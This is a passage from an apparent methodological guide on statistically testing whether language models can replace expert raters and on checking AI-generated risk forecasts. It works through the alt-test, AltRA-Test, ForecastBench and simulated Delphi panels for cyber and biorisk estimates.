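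The margin is the largest gap the researchers will accept. Fleming (2007) describes non-inferiority trials as studies designed to rule out that a new treatment is "unacceptably worse" than the standard one. The test starts by assuming that the new treatment is unacceptably worse, so a small sample now makes it harder to pass. In the example, the interval extends to 49 points, so the model fails with any sensible margin.

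A non-inferiority test is usually the right choice for the safety team. The model is cheaper and faster than an expert, so the team can accept slightly worse results, and it has no reason to reject a model for being better. But a carelessly run comparison can help a model pass. If the experts are tired or badly briefed, their results get worse and the gap between them and the model shrinks.

### How much harm the margin permits

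*The Non-Inferiority Margin*, a set of course notes, calls the margin "a clinical and ethical judgment" that researchers have to defend before the trial begins. The notes describe a two-step method from the FDA, whose current guidance is *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). Researchers first establish M1, the whole benefit of the standard drug over a placebo. A new drug that was worse than the standard drug by M1 might do nothing. Researchers then choose M2, the amount of that benefit patients could reasonably give up.

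The safety team can use the same two steps. Suppose an expert catches 60% of the reports that a colleague marks, while a simple keyword search catches 45%. The expert beats the search by only 15 percentage points, so with a margin of 20 points the team could accept a model that is worse than the search.

For the second step, the team can convert the margin into missed reports. If it receives 1,000 dangerous reports a year, each percentage point allows ten more misses. With a margin of five points, the team would accept up to 50 extra misses a year, and it should be willing to say so to the people those misses could harm.

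This step will always involve judgment. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies complained the FDA had defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and that the final guidance didn't offer a new definition. The European Medicines Agency is revising its advice on margins and has released a draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) for comment.

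### The Alternative Annotator Test, step by step

Calderon and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for language models, the Alternative Annotator Test or alt-test. They recommend at least three human raters and say that 50 to 100 cases are usually enough. With a panel of experts, it works like this:

1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each case, measure how closely the model matches the remaining experts, and how closely the left-out expert does. For labels, this is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label. For scores, it depends on the size of the differences.
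3. Calculate two advantage probabilities: the share of cases in which the model is at least as close as the left-out expert, and the share in which the expert is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the expert's advantage probability exceeds the model's by less than the margin.
5. Do the same for every other expert, and correct for having run several tests.
6. Count the experts that the model has beaten in this sense. It passes if it wins against at least half of them.

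Suppose three experts and the model score 100 reports for severity. Compared with the first expert, the model is further from the other two on 20 reports, closer on 12 and tied on 68. The expert's advantage probability is 0.88 and the model's is 0.80, so the mean difference is 0.08. Each report counts as 1, −1 or 0, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.56. The test statistic is:

*t* = (mean difference − margin) ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √*n*)

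With a margin of 0.2, *t* is −0.12 ÷ 0.056, or about −2.1. The p-value is 0.018, so before any correction the model wins against this expert. With a margin of 0.1, *t* is only about −0.4 and the model doesn't win.

The correction, called the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, limits the expected share of wins that are false. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and gives each rank its own threshold. For three experts and the usual 5% limit, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. If the model got a p-value of 0.018 against all three experts, it would win all three comparisons. If it got 0.018 against only one expert and did much worse against the others, it would win none, because 0.018 is above the first threshold.

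Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They reason that a model saves more money when it replaces an expert, and that experts' ratings are more reliable. On the 100 reports in the example, the model would therefore win against an expert but not against a student, because the 0.15 margin gives a *t* of −1.2.

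The suggested margins come partly from an analysis of four older models on ten datasets. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3, and nearly all failed with margins below 0.05. The analysis shows where the choice of margin affects the result, but not how much harm any margin permits. For risk assessment, the rule allows the largest loss when the model replaces the raters whose work is probably the most consequential. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes as a possible reason, so the safety team should set its own margin.

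### A program that never flags anything can pass

The alt-test can pass a poor model when most cases have the same label. In the earlier example of 100 reports, three experts each mark ten as high risk, and the model misses seven of the panel's ten high-risk reports. Compared with each expert, the model is worse on one report, better on two and tied on 97. With a margin of 0.1, it beats all three experts.

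A program that never flags anything would also beat all three experts in this test, even though it would do worse than each of them on four reports, better on two and the same on 94.

Leaving out one of three experts leaves only two to compare against. If those two disagree about a report, "high risk" and "not high risk" each match one of them, so the model and the left-out expert tie whichever labels they give. With two labels and three experts, the model can therefore lose only on reports where all three experts agree and it contradicts them. Six of the model's seven misses are reports that one expert also didn't mark as high risk, so they don't count against the model in this test.

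Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the test by giving the same answer every time. In a set of news summaries that experts scored for consistency, 89% of the scores were 5. Mistral-7B, a small model that also gave mostly 5s, passed on consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset barely correlated with the experts' (0.12).

Their remedy is to weight each case in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is among the remaining experts. In the 100 reports, this gives each high-risk report nine times the weight of any other report, if tied votes split evenly. The program that never flags anything then fails with a margin of 0.2. The safety team's model still passes with a margin of 0.2 but fails with 0.1. Weighting makes the unanimous high-risk reports count for more, but it can't break the ties on the reports that divided the experts. A larger panel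 would help, because four remaining experts can split three to one.

A second variant is for a team that has only one expert. It tests whether the model's ratings are closer to the expert's than those of less qualified people are. The safety team could have a senior security engineer and three junior analysts rate the same reports as the model. Passing would show that the model is a better stand-in for the engineer than the analysts are, which is useful to know if the analysts would otherwise do the work, but it wouldn't show that the model is as good as the engineer. Calderon and colleagues concede that they can't stop someone from choosing weak raters for the comparison, and ask researchers to publish details about the raters and their ratings.

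### AltRA-Test, for experts who rate different cases

The alt-test requires each expert to rate many cases, at least 30 for the usual statistics. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) tried it with 288 people who each compared ten pairs of texts, and found that this was too few per person for the count of wins to be informative. It reported the model's average advantage probability instead. This probability is easy to understand, but it has no passing mark, and ties raise it. In the safety team's example, it would be 96% for the program that never flags anything.

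Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for this situation. It needs at least three ratings of each case, but it doesn't matter who gave them. The steps are:

1. Resample the cases, as in the bootstrap for kappa.
2. Draw three experts' ratings for each case. These form the human panel.
3. Make a copy in which the model's rating replaces one of the three, chosen at random. This is the mixed panel.
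4. Calculate the agreement within each panel, usually as Krippendorff's alpha.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the mixed panel's agreement stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repeats.

For panels of three, the margin is:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − agreement within the human panel)

The model is allowed to increase the panel's disagreement by up to a tenth. An alpha of 0.90 among the experts may therefore fall by 0.01, and an alpha of 0.20 by 0.08. The margin shrinks in proportion for larger panels, because replacing one rating among ten changes agreement less than replacing one among three.

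AltRA-Test gives a better answer for the safety team's 100 reports. The experts' alpha is about 0.56, so the margin is about 0.04. Replacing an expert's rating with the model's lowers alpha to about 0.48, so the model fails. The program that never flags anything lowers it to about 0.25. Alpha accounts for how rarely the panel flags a report, so a model can't pass just by agreeing with the experts on the easy reports.

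To check the test, Omar and colleagues simulated raters whose error rates they controlled. With 200 cases and four possible labels, the test accepted 98% of the models that made fewer errors than the humans and only about 1% of those that made more. With 100 cases, it accepted 88% of the better models. With two labels, it accepted only 82% of the better models, even with 200 cases. A team that sorts reports into "high risk" and "not high risk" should therefore plan for more than the 100 cases that often suffice elsewhere.

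They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. As mentioned earlier, there were 71 passes out of 201, or 95 with the best prompt for each model. The task mattered more than the model. With the default prompt, every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on rating the severity of hate speech, a task closer to risk assessment.

The higher figure is probably a little inflated. Each model had up to five attempts with different prompts on the same cases, so some of the 24 extra passes may be due to luck. The safety team should choose its prompt using other reports, then run the test once.

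One dataset of photographs had reliable labels to check the results against. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but naming the object in a photograph is much more clear-cut than judging how dangerous an incident is.

The alt-test and AltRA-Test often disagree. Omar and colleagues ran both on 94 combinations, using a margin of 0.1 for the alt-test, and the tests gave different answers in 26. On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test passed nine models and the alt-test passed none. AltRA-Test did better in the simulations, but on real data the team usually can't tell which answer is right, so it has to pick its test before it sees the results.

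### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, test whether a model can take one person's place in a group of human raters without changing how much the group agrees. They replace all of one person's ratings with the model's, calculate alpha, and repeat this for each person. The model passes their Statistical Turing Test if alpha is neither much lower nor much higher than it was with people alone.

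Researchers set the margin by comparing the first group of raters with a second group who rate the same cases. If one group's alpha is 0.60 and the other's is 0.50, the gap is 0.10, and researchers allow the model a fraction of it, such as half. The margin is then based on an existing difference between people, but that difference may be unrelated to harm. The two groups could also have nearly the same alpha by chance, which would leave almost no margin.

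GPT-4o mini passed the test for film ratings but failed it for judging whether political statements were true. He et al. argue that fact-checking is harder because it requires knowledge and evidence.

| | Film ratings | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
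| Margin (and its variation between runs) | 0.025 (±0.014) | 0.034 (±0.030) |
| Result for the model | Pass | Fail |

The numbers only weakly support that explanation. Average agreement hardly changed on either task, and the margin for political statements varied so much between runs that the failure may be mostly noise. The people also agreed with each other so little that random labels barely lowered alpha.

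The p-values are also a problem because the test treats every resampled value of alpha as a new observation. Researchers can therefore get a smaller p-value by resampling more often, without collecting any more ratings. On the film ratings, the p-values did tend to fall as the number of resamples rose, which He et al. interpret as greater stability. AltRA-Test avoids the problem because it uses the 5th percentile of the resampled results, and more resampling only makes the estimate of that percentile more precise.

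| | Alt-test | AltRA-Test | Statistical Turing Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of test | Non-inferiority | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
| What the model replaces | Each expert in turn | One random rating per case | All of one person's ratings |
| Margin | Fixed, usually 0.1 to 0.2 | A tenth of the experts' disagreement | A fraction of the gap between two human groups |
| Ratings needed | At least three people who rate many of the same cases | At least three ratings per case, from anyone | Two groups who rate the same cases |
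| Suggested cases | 50 to 100 | About 100 | At least 80 |

An equivalence test makes sense if the aim is to imitate people, for example in a study of how opinions vary. It is a poor way to choose a safety tool because it can reject better models. When Omar and colleagues added an upper limit to AltRA-Test and kept the same margin, the share of better models that passed fell from 98% to 3%.

### When the experts disagree or are wrong

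AltRA-Test is easier to pass when the experts disagree more, because its margin grows with their disagreement. Omar and colleagues designed it this way so that it would also work for subjective tasks. In their simulations, a model that gave random labels never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed 62 to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05. They therefore advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

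Some of their own results are below that limit. On ratings of synthetic speech, where people's agreement was 0.05, all seven models passed with their best prompts. Omar and colleagues say that such a pass may justify replacing people with the model, but that the ratings may contain no useful signal. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses had a reliability of 0.186 for severity of harm, on a similar scale, which would also put them just under the limit.

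Disagreement among experts can make the alt-test harder or easier to pass. Inconsistent experts make the results noisier, which makes passing harder. But passing becomes easier if the experts are worse than the model, or if they are inconsistent and have many labels to choose from. Calderon and colleagues reply that a model should pass if it is more reliable than the available people. They ask researchers to report how much the raters agree and, when agreement is low, to use more cases and a margin of at most 0.1. Passing a more reliable model is reasonable if those people would otherwise do the work, but a safety team could also train its experts better.

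The tests also reward a model for agreeing with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets an advantage probability of 1, the maximum. If four of five experts overlook a command that deleted a backup, and the fifth expert and the model both notice it, the alt-test counts the model as worse than each of the four and tied with the fifth.

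Researchers can give more weight to particular experts or to cases where only one person flagged a problem, as Calderon and colleagues suggest for subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech. But they would have to decide whom to trust before knowing who was right. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the model separately against each group of raters. They tried this on 123 people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when compared with all the raters together, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters, but with 13 tests, a model has many chances to fail by bad luck.

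Group tests can reveal that a model ignores a minority's view, but they can't show whether the minority is right. Omar and colleagues also note that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with the humans. In the case of the deleted backup, someone has to check the server log to find out what happened.

### The gravest cases need their own test

The alt-test's average can hide the most important failures because it gives every comparison equal weight. A model that loses ten comparisons, all on severe incidents such as a deleted database, gets the same result as one that loses ten on trivial incidents such as a typing error.

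Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each part of a task separately. In their results, every model that rated photographs of skin lesions passed the test for colour features but struggled with shape, such as whether the border was irregular. Calderon and colleagues also allow researchers to give some labels more weight, or to require the model to beat more than half of the experts when the stakes are high. Requiring more wins can still hide a weakness in one part of the task, because each win is an average over all the cases.

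The safety team should run a separate non-inferiority test on severe incidents, with a narrower margin. That takes a lot of cases. If the model is truly as good as the expert, and the differences vary as much as in the severity example, these are the numbers it needs for an 80% chance of winning one comparison, before any correction:

| Margin | Severe cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 194 |
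| 0.05 | 776 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. If 2% of reports are severe, the team would have to review about 9,700 reports to find 194 severe ones. Until it has enough severe cases, it can let the model sort the ordinary reports and have experts assess any that might be severe, as long as something other than the model decides which reports go to the experts.

### One seat or the whole panel

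All three tests compare the model with one person at a time. The safety team wants to replace three. Suppose each expert is right about 80% of reports and their errors are unrelated. The majority of three is then right about 90% of the time. This is what happens if a model takes over, again with unrelated errors:

| Who decides | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
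| Two experts and the model, by majority | 90% | 83% |
| The model alone | 80% | 60% |

The two remaining experts outvote the weaker model whenever they agree, which hides most of its errors. Even a model that is exactly as good as an expert makes twice as many errors as the panel. The team would also lose split votes as a warning that a report is difficult.

Calderon and colleagues write that researchers whose model passes can "confidently rely on" its ratings, and He and colleagues suggest that such a model could then label cases at scale. These conclusions are fair if a single person would otherwise have rated each case, as often happens with large datasets, but they don't follow for a team whose decisions currently depend on three people.

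To test whether the model can replace the whole panel, the team could recruit six experts and divide them at random into two panels of three. It would count how many of the reports that the first panel marks high-risk are also marked high-risk by the second panel, and how many by the model. If the second panel catches eight in ten and the team can accept a model that catches one fewer in every ten, the whole confidence interval for the gap between the second panel's rate and the model's has to be below ten percentage points.

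## Checking probabilities when the risk cannot be observed

Before releasing a new AI model, a safety team may need to know the chance that a criminal group will use it to break into a company next year. An AI system can supply an estimate in seconds, but the team cannot look up the true probability, the way it could read a server log to find out whether an AI agent deleted a backup. How far the team can check the estimate depends on whether later events will show it to be right or wrong.

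### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose three people each forecast five possible incidents for next month, and only the data leak happens:

| Possible incident | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
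| Data leak | 1 | 20% | 60% | 2% |
| Deleted backup | 0 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Server outage | 0 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Stolen password | 0 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Runaway cloud bill | 0 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| **Brier score** | | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

B's score, for example, is (0.40² + 4 × 0.10²) ÷ 5 = 0.04. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. A gave each of the five incidents a 20% chance and one happened, so A is perfectly calibrated here, but A's forecasts don't help anyone decide which incident to prepare for. B scores better by singling out the leak. Five forecasts are far too few to measure calibration, so analysts collect hundreds, group them by stated probability, and compare each group's probability with the share of its events that happened.

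C's probabilities are a tenth of A's, yet C's score is only slightly worse. This is a problem when assessing rare risks. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the error adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected Brier score, and this amount is tiny when *p* and *q* are both small.

### Risks that never resolve

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities.

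Suppose those capabilities arrive and 1.5% is correct. Someone who still says 0.3% would have an expected Brier score only about 1% worse than someone who says 1.5%. The gap would be about 16% with a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, but it would still take a very long record to tell the two apart. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% under the lower estimate and 86% under the higher one, so a decade without one is weak evidence for either.

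That risk could at least be checked against an outcome in principle, but the chance that an attack succeeds given a certain AI model usually can't. The model may be hypothetical. If it exists, researchers won't see most of the failed attacks, and they seldom know which model an attacker used. They also can't rerun the same year without the model to see how much difference it made.

A full risk model can still make loosely testable predictions. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts ten times as much damage as in a world without AI. If consistent yearly figures show no effect on damage, that is significant evidence against the model, though it doesn't show which of its many estimates was wrong.

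### AI systems against superforecasters

AI systems have a long public record of forecasting events whose outcomes later become known. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares them with superforecasters, people with a history of unusually accurate forecasts. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which software generates from public data such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions taken from four forecasting platforms. One example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

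In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In a test that assumes equal accuracy, the leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and a Google DeepMind entry had 0.14. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the accuracy is equal. The Institute wrote that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

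Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected a week later in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaints were that the human forecasts date from 2024, that the superforecasters worked largely alone, and that AI systems may be copying market prices.

The complaint about the date is valid, mainly because it leaves so little human data. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed the public data and found that 39 superforecasters had forecast once, in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved. AI systems answered up to 3,076 market questions, all different from the humans' questions. ForecastBench adjusts for this by subtracting the market's own Brier score on each question. On that measure, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035), and Cassi AI's system beat it by 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040). Those intervals are far too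 wide to rank the two. The difference in questions matters much less. Dominus found that correcting for the humans' slightly unfavourable mix of questions improved their score by less than 0.001.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts the benchmark's average at about eight forecasters per question, while the company's own basic service uses at least 16, who can also update their forecasts. It also cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. The complaint about teams is a valid objection to any claim that AI equals the best that people can do, but it matters less to someone who would otherwise ask a few experts to work alone.

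Copying is a real problem on the benchmark as a whole. ForecastBench's managers had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. But copying can't explain the leading system's score. Dominus worked out what a pure copier would get on the Brier Index, a version of the score on which 50 is the result of always saying 50% and 100 is perfect:

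| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some used them. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, so most would have done better by copying it. None did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Without the correction, both Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters would be significantly better than the price. Dominus thinks it is fair to judge these two without it because other people had already singled them out. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were always the reference group.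 But the Institute singled out Cassi AI's system because it ranked so high on largely the same data, so part of its lead may be luck.

The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. The round will be more conclusive if people and AI systems answer the same questions on the same day, both with and without seeing the market price.

Even a clear result would do little to answer the safety team's question. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders consider them nearly settled. Jackson and colleagues also note that such benchmarks haven't yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. A system that is excellent at forecasting interest rates could still be poor at judging how useful a hacking tool is to a criminal.

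### Are domain experts the right standard?

Domain experts know more about hacking tools than superforecasters do, but their probability estimates are not necessarily better. The Forecasting Research Institute tested both groups in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The tournament also asked about nearer-term events, and dozens of those questions had resolved by 2025.

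The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. They thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters thought it less likely than the experts did. People who did well on the shorter-term questions didn't tend to give either higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks, so the record doesn't help in choosing between 6% and 1%.

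One hypothetical capability in the biorisk study was an AI matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected this after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. The participants' estimate of the epidemic risk could still be sound, because predicting how fast AI will improve and judging how a capable AI would affect that risk are different skills. But the error about timing is a reason to distrust any risk estimate that depends on when experts expect a capability to arrive.

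A model that disagrees with domain experts about AI risk isn't necessarily wrong. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought good generalist forecasters could compete with specialists on certain estimates, though others doubted they could do so on highly technical ones. The safety team could include both generalists and specialists and give each person some questions that will resolve within a year, such as when an AI will first solve a particular security task. Their scores won't validate their other estimates, but they will show who is badly overconfident.

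### A human panel and a simulated one

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) compared human and simulated experts' estimates for a risk that can't be checked against an outcome, a ransomware attack on a small company by criminals with AI help. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part in a modified Delphi study. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, with each level defined by the hardest task the AI could solve on a security benchmark. For the simulated panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five security specialists with different backgrounds.

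The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, within 6% on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. This matters because the factors multiply:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If a simulated panel agrees exactly with the human panel about the chance of success but gives half the human figure for each of the other three factors, its total is an eighth of the human total. Small gaps in the probabilities also compound. If an attack has six steps and the simulated panel's probability for each is 6% lower than the human panel's, its probability for the whole attack is 31% lower. In the study, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger than the simulated panel's, in places more than ten times as large, although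 the comparison of probabilities alone suggested a close match.

The simulated estimates also didn't always rise with capability. The prompt said that the hypothetical AI could solve every task up to and including the one shown, so the estimates should never have fallen as the tasks got harder, but for some factors they did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have reacted to how relevant a task looked, or that their ranking of the tasks by difficulty was wrong. They also point out that the human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give rising estimates. The safety team could test this by showing some of its experts the tasks one at a time in random order.

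The human panel had flaws. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same estimate at every level of capability. Murray and colleagues also measured whether experts reported wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some outliers were apparently far too confident.

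### Testing the method on questions with answers

Evaluators who cannot check a risk estimate directly can still test the same method on similar questions with known answers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built simulated Delphi panels, each with five specialists and a mediator. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. They disqualify a method that fails these tests but don't treat passing as proof that its risk estimates are right.

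The proxy task was to predict how well AI agents do on three security benchmarks. Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the others, and asked it to predict the hidden rate. Across the benchmarks, the predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.87 to 0.95.

They compared this with simple baselines. On two of the benchmarks, the baseline was to guess the mean of the remaining agents, and its correlation with the truth was −1.00. That sounds like a crushing defeat for the baseline, but it follows from the design:

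guess = (total of all rates − hidden rate) ÷ (number of agents − 1)

Because the baseline guesses each agent's rate by averaging the others, a higher hidden rate always produces a lower guess. If three agents score 10%, 20% and 60%, the guesses are 40%, 35% and 15%. Almost any sensible method would beat this baseline. A fairer one would rank the agents by general ability and take the midpoint of the two neighbours' rates. One of the simulated experts did much the same when it reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than one model in the table and stronger than another, and chose a number in between.

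The same quirk affects the next test, in which Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and descriptions of the agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The correlation fell from above 0.85 to around zero or below. They describe the difference as a shift from noise to signal. But a panel that sees only anonymous numbers has little reason to guess far from their average, which automatically pushes the correlation below zero. The drop therefore exaggerates how much the evidence helped. The panel clearly used the descriptions, but its average error in percentage points would be a fairer measure of the benefit.

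A model that had memorised Cybench results from its training data would need the names to find them, so the low score without names isn't evidence against memorisation, although Lorenz and Fritz also read it that way. A later version of their paper has better checks, which suggest that memory probably explains little of the performance. When asked to recall the scores with no table to work from, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 points in the real task. On agents whose results came out after the models' training data ended, the errors rose only to 5.3 and 6.7 points.

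The later version also reports Brier scores, 0.129 for GPT-5.1 and 0.128 for Opus 4.1 when every benchmark task counts as one event. They can be split up:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score someone would get by always giving the overall average, and here that score is 0.163. Resolution is the gain from telling strong agents from weak ones, and miscalibration is the loss from probabilities that are too high or too low. GPT-5.1's score is 0.006 (miscalibration) − 0.040 (resolution) + 0.163 (uncertainty) = 0.129. Its miscalibration was therefore low, though 95% of the tasks came from a single benchmark.

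Evaluators can add evidence as well as remove it. Lorenz and Fritz used AI models to repeat a 2019 study by Bamber and colleagues, in which experts estimated how far melting ice sheets would raise the sea. Estimates close to the experts' would mean little, since the study could have been in the models' training data. But Lorenz and Fritz also gave the GPT-5.1 panel measurements from after 2018, which showed ice loss close to its earlier trend. The panel lowered its estimates by about 20%, for example from 1,178 to 941 millimetres for the year 2300 under high warming. A decrease makes sense, but its size is harder to defend because the measurements covered only two to five years. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size is right.

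### From the proxy to the risk

For the proxy question, the panel estimates a missing number from a table of similar ones, but for the real question, the risk of an attack, it has only one baseline figure and no nearby values to interpolate between.

Lorenz and Fritz's own results suggest how much this matters. They also reran the ransomware study, and these are the final median estimates for the most capable AI:

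| | Baseline without AI | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Total attempts | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

The last row is only rough because it multiplies medians. But two models with nearly the same Brier score on the proxy differ by a factor of 19 on the number of attacks. At least one of them must be badly wrong, and their proxy scores didn't show it. GPT-5.1 is closer to the human experts, but nobody has checked their figures either. The direction of the error also varies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human experts in the original study, while Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave nearly six times as many attackers.

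The safety team should therefore pick proxies that resemble the estimate it needs. It could test estimates of the number of future attackers by withholding past counts of criminal groups and asking the panel to estimate them. It could test estimates of the chance of a successful attack by having the panel predict the results of exercises in which people attack a test network with and without an AI's help. Lorenz and Fritz suggest such exercises, along with long-term comparisons against real incidents, though both are hard to run.

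### Five points from one panel

The third study Lorenz and Fritz reproduced was *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025). Seven experts in two panels estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with an AI's help, given the hardest Cybench task the AI could solve. Without AI, the chance was 25%. Lorenz and Fritz report that GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Panel A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed by 16.6.

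The published figures imply that GPT-5.1's average distance from Panel B is between about 16 and 22 points. Its average distance from Panel A was 5.0 points over five tasks, or 25 points in total. At least 12 of those came from one task, where GPT-5.1 gave 51% or more, Panel A gave 39% and Panel B gave 30%, which put GPT-5.1 further from Panel B than Panel A was. Even if the remaining points, at most 13, were all in Panel B's direction, GPT-5.1 would be only slightly closer to Panel B on average than Panel A was. GPT-5.1 was therefore close to Panel A, and its distance from Panel B was about the same as the distance between the two panels, or greater.

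The closeness to Panel A is also less impressive than it sounds, because five rising numbers are easy to match. The last two columns of this table start from the 25% baseline and add the same amount for each harder task:

| Time the fastest human team needed | Panel A | Panel B | Add 10 points | Add 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 25% | 25% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 35% | 30% |
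| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 55% | 40% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 65% | 45% |

Adding ten points each time gives numbers that differ from Panel A's by about 5 points on average, as GPT-5.1's do. Adding five points each time gives numbers that differ from Panel B's by about the same amount. These rules look better than they are because the step sizes were chosen using the answers. But the rules use no knowledge of security, so a difference of 5 points can't show that a model has any.

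The gap between two human panels is a lenient standard for judging an AI's estimate. An estimate exactly halfway between these panels would be 8.3 points from each, so it would be closer to both than they are to each other, even if both panels were wrong.

The panels disagreed about whether the benchmark means much. Panel A thought that an AI able to solve such hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Panel B thought that real malware work is messier than isolated puzzles, so the AI would add little. Krys, who worked on the later ransomware study, likewise says that some experts found their benchmark task irrelevant to the attack step they had to estimate. A simulated panel that matches Panel A agrees with one side of this dispute but adds no new reason to think that side is right. An earlier simulated panel that Murray and colleagues tested also matched one of two human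 groups, but apparently the more cautious one.

For the three hardest tasks, Panel A had three people and Panel B had two. With groups this small, GPT-5.1 might have matched neither panel if the experts had been different, or if the same experts had been split differently between the panels.

### A question that changed after the answers

In the ransomware study, one mismatch between the human experts and the simulated panels came from the wording. The experts' worksheet said that victims pay in 30% of successful attacks and that the average payment is $550,000. The question asked for the mean ransom across all successful attacks, which is 0.30 × $550,000, or $165,000. The human experts answered roughly $550,000, which is the average when a victim pays. In each simulated panel, four of the five members started near $165,000.

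Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask clearly how much a victim pays when they do pay. Every simulated expert's initial estimate was then within 6% of $550,000.

This is a good diagnosis but weak evidence of agreement. The simulated experts had read the original question more literally than the people had, and the new wording moved them to the human reading. If the risk model then applies $550,000 to every successful attack, it overstates ransom losses more than threefold, and the humans and the AI now make the same mistake.

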